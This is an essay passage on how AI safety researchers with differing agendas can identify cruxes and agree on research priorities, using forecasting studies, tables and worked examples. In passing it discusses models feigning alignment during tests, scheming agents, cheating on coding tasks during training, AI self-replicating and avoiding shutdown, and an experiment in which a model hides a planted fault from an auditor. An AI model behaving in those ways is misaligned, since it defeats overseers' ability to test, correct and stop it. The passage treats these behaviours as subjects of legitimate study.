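Researchers who work on current models believe they are learning things that may help to align superintelligence. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) summarises their case that, at the very least, the work will let people safely use models a generation or two more advanced, which can then speed up alignment research. One of their tools is the model organism, a model they deliberately give a known fault to test whether a remedy works.

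The case for interpretability starts from the limits of observing a model's behaviour. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can be better at acting aligned during a test, but won't necessarily be better at not thinking about the deception. He wants researchers to examine a model's internals during training to detect misalignment, including faults that no behavioural test would reveal.

Scalable oversight researchers want to supervise systems whose work no human can reliably check. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Geoffrey Irving and his co-writers raise the same concern about automated alignment research in a post narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026). They describe such research as aiming to estimate the probability that the next generation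 of agents isn't scheming. Several of the tasks involved are hard to check, so a mistaken estimate might look much like a sound one.

Theorists of agency ask what any highly capable mind would be like, however developers build it. *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024) argues that such a mind must have a source of new knowledge, and that acquiring knowledge on that scale changes the mind deeply and puts strong pressure on everything in it. On this view, a central question is whether a system's goals survive its own learning and self-modification (reflective stability).

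Theory can also produce results about ordinary assistants. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* presents a theorem about one person who asks how a colleague might try to upset her and another who asks how to upset a colleague. Both need much the same information. An assistant that gives everyone the same advice can't fully help the first person without fully helping the second. To be both helpful and safe, it has to find out who is asking. But an assistant that is good at this may also be good at recognising a safety test, which is the kind of awareness that worries Jha and colleagues.

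Researchers with rival agendas can value the same question very differently. One example is "How can developers stop a model from cheating on its coding tasks during training?" This is central for someone who works on current models, because researchers have found that such cheating can make a model misaligned much more generally. It is nearly irrelevant to a theorist who expects a capable mind to remake itself as it learns, because the answer describes habits that may not last.

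Others think that answering it would do harm. In Halberstadt's summary, they argue that developers need some alignment before they can release a model, so the work speeds up the leading companies. They also argue that it may prevent a visible failure that would have persuaded people to pause AI research. These three experts might want to give the question 5, 1 and −5. On a scale from 1 to 5, the last two would both give it a 1, so organisers should let raters mark a question as harmful.

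### Searching for cruxes

A crux is a belief such that, if a person changed it, that person's priorities would change too. To look for one, people can break a broad dispute into smaller claims until they find where they part. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, did this with three claims:

1. Today's AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs.
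2. That will remain true of early superintelligences.
3. Even so, rare misbehaviour gives misalignment more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

RohanS put the probability of the first claim at about 90%, and of the second at about 80% if the first is true, which makes about 72% for both. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that his disagreement began at the third. They could therefore skip arguing about how well current models behave and discuss how much damage rare failures might do. The third claim also matters for a shortlist, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to fund the search for very rare failures.

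Some disagreements are harder to break down into cruxes. The critic who debated Hubinger listed some candidates but thought their disagreement couldn't be reduced to one to five of them.

The two sides must also expect a good crux to turn out differently. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. They agree to watch whether an evaluator finds a particular dangerous ability by 2030. The worried expert thinks there is a 50% chance of this and would move their risk estimate to 25% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance and would move to 1% if it happens and zero if it doesn't. The gap between their risk estimates would be 24 percentage points if the evaluator finds the ability and 15 if not.

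If the sceptic is right about the chance of a positive finding, the average gap will be 15.9 points, about four less than now; if the worried expert is right, it will be 19.5, almost the same as now. Each person's present estimate already allows for the evidence they expect, so people learn most from results that surprise them. Organisers can ask both sides to predict a test's result, and drop the test as a crux if the predictions match and both sides would move by similar amounts.

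### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind. The largest on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

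Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also searched for cruxes that would mostly be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
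| The same chance at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap between the groups' forecasts narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts. One of the best cruxes is expected to close only about 5% of the remaining gap when it is resolved in 2030.

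The organisers found moderate evidence against the simplest explanations, since participants had put in the time and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the results pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Even so, 80 hours of work had little effect on the typical sceptic, which makes it less likely that the unconcerned experts in Field's survey would change their minds after learning a few concepts.

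Deeper assumptions seem to have mattered more. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Social influence may also have played a part, since both groups thought it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds.

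This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle such differences in a two-day workshop, but the organisers had chosen people whose estimates differed by a factor of 250. Members of an alignment panel probably disagree less about the size of the risk and more about how to reduce it. The participants were also judging the AI of early 2023, so it would be worth asking them again.

The project did better at identifying where the groups disagreed. Both expected powerful AI this century, and their estimates of the chance of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed mainly about how soon the harm would come, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A panel could write open questions about most of these.

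It also found a test that both sides wanted. The sceptics would become more worried if METR or a similar evaluator found that AI can replicate itself and avoid being shut down, and the concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. Most of the other leading cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

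### Ranking under each assumption

Experts who can't agree on how hard alignment will be can still say what they would fund in each case. In this invented example, three experts agree on how much a grant would achieve in an easy world and in a hard one, on a scale from 0 to 10, but disagree about which world they are in:

| Research topic | Value if alignment is easy | Value if it is hard | Expert who is 80% sure it is easy | Expert at 50% | Expert who is 80% sure it is hard |
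|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults that tests detect | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Detecting deception from a model's internals | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Monitoring AI agents at work | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Each expert has a different favourite, though they agree on every value in the first two columns. All three rank monitoring first or second, so a funder with two grants could safely give it one. Fixing faults ranks above work on internals whenever the chance of an easy world is above 56%, so experts who put that chance at 60% and 90% would still rank those two topics in the same order. If the experts had disagreed about the first two columns, the organisers would have known that the dispute was about the research itself and discussed that instead.

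The same method works for assumptions about politics. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts a plan for a global pause in AI development with a plan for a world where the race continues. The pause needs public awareness and technology to verify compliance. If the race continues, the companies that take alignment seriously need a lead over their rivals and good alignment teams to use it. Alexander objects to giving up readiness for the race in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. A panel could rank questions separately under each plan without first agreeing on which outcome is more likely.

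The assumptions have to be clear enough for someone to check later. For example, "human reviewers will still find 95% of planted faults in the best models of 2028" can be checked, while "alignment is easy" is too vague.

### Backing the same work for different reasons

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, the evaluation of self-replication appealed to both sides of the forecasting project. Similarly, one camp can support data filtering because it can remove biased material, and another because it can remove dangerous knowledge.

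Rival camps can often agree most quickly by backing the same project for different reasons, but the agreement can fail when the work begins. As the discursive dilemma shows, a panel can back a project while a majority rejects each reason for it. Jha and colleagues give a practical example in which several camps may support outside audits of AI models, but those concerned about harm to society want audits for demographic bias and those concerned about takeover want tests for self-replication. If the panel agrees only on "audits", one camp may get nothing it wanted. The panel can avoid this by writing down what the project must deliver for each camp and checking that one budget covers it all.

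### Two writers who converged

A recent debate had a better result than the forecasting project. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to stop. They report that they convinced each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot".

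There is some reason to believe them. They had used the same procedure in an earlier debate without converging like this, so it doesn't produce agreement automatically. They also published two separate statements, which meant neither had to accept the other's wording.

But their task was easier than the forecasters'. Both wanted to reduce AI risk, and they were discussing how to divide effort between two options, where compromise is natural. They were also two volunteers rather than representatives of opposing camps. The post presents their final statements, so readers have to rely on the writers' own account of how far each of them moved. Readers could have measured the change if each had privately written down, before the exchange, after it and a month later, what share of the next $10 million should go to alignment.

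### When agreement means little

Vague wording easily produces false agreement. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks a little concern is appropriate and someone who expects a disaster can both accept the first statement.

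Organisers can test an agreed question by asking participants, before and after the meeting, to rate five specific projects that would count as work on it. If the ratings differ as widely afterwards as they did before, the group has agreed only on the wording. Organisers can also repeat the final vote in private a few weeks later. A fall in support would suggest that some participants had agreed out of politeness. The panel in the Delphi study of AI risks was still divided over misalignment after three rounds of anonymous comments, so a group that agrees on it in an afternoon should be able to explain what changed.

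An absent camp is harder to detect because there are no answers to compare. If people who think work on current models is harmful refuse to take jobs at AI companies, as some now urge, a meeting of company researchers will probably agree that the work is valuable, even if nobody there has learned anything new. Recruiting from published papers may not help. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite their own community. Organisers could send the draft shortlist to someone from each missing camp and publish the reply beside it.

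Agreement is more likely to reflect learning when people can name the argument or result that persuaded them, and when they also change their predictions about future experiments. It is even more convincing when someone lowers their rating of a topic they are paid to work on.

### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a panel agrees to prioritise the question "How can developers make models more truthful without creating new risks?" Every camp can accept it, because nobody opposes truthfulness and each camp can decide for itself what counts as a new risk.

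Jha and colleagues suggest a sharper version. They ask at what rates methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming. This puts the two concerns in the same experiment, but the camps could still argue about which abilities count. A panel could go further:

> Researchers train a model to hide a known fault, then apply a standard method for reducing false statements. How much more often does the model now hide the fault from an auditor? If the method halves the number of false statements but the model successfully hides the fault 15% of the time instead of 10%, should developers use it?

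Before discussing it, each participant writes down a prediction, a decision, and what result would change their priorities. The answers might look like this:

| Participant's main concern | Predicted rate of hiding | Use the method if the rate reaches 15%? | Result that would change their priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable products | 10% | Yes | A rate above 20% |
| Deception by future models | 15% | Only with better monitoring | No increase with any of several methods |
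| Theory of agents | No prediction | No view | None |

The participants now disagree openly about two things. One is the prediction, which a large enough experiment can settle. With 100 audits before and 100 after, a rise from 10% to 15% would be only about one standard error, but with 1,000 of each it would be more than three. The other is how much risk of deception to accept for fewer false statements, which more data may not resolve.

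The theorist's answers show that this question matters to other researchers' agendas but not to the theorist's own. The panel could ask the theorist to propose a question whose answer would matter to them, and then rewrite it in the same way. If the two questions rest on different premises, the portfolio argument gives the panel a reason to fund both without claiming that either one serves every camp.
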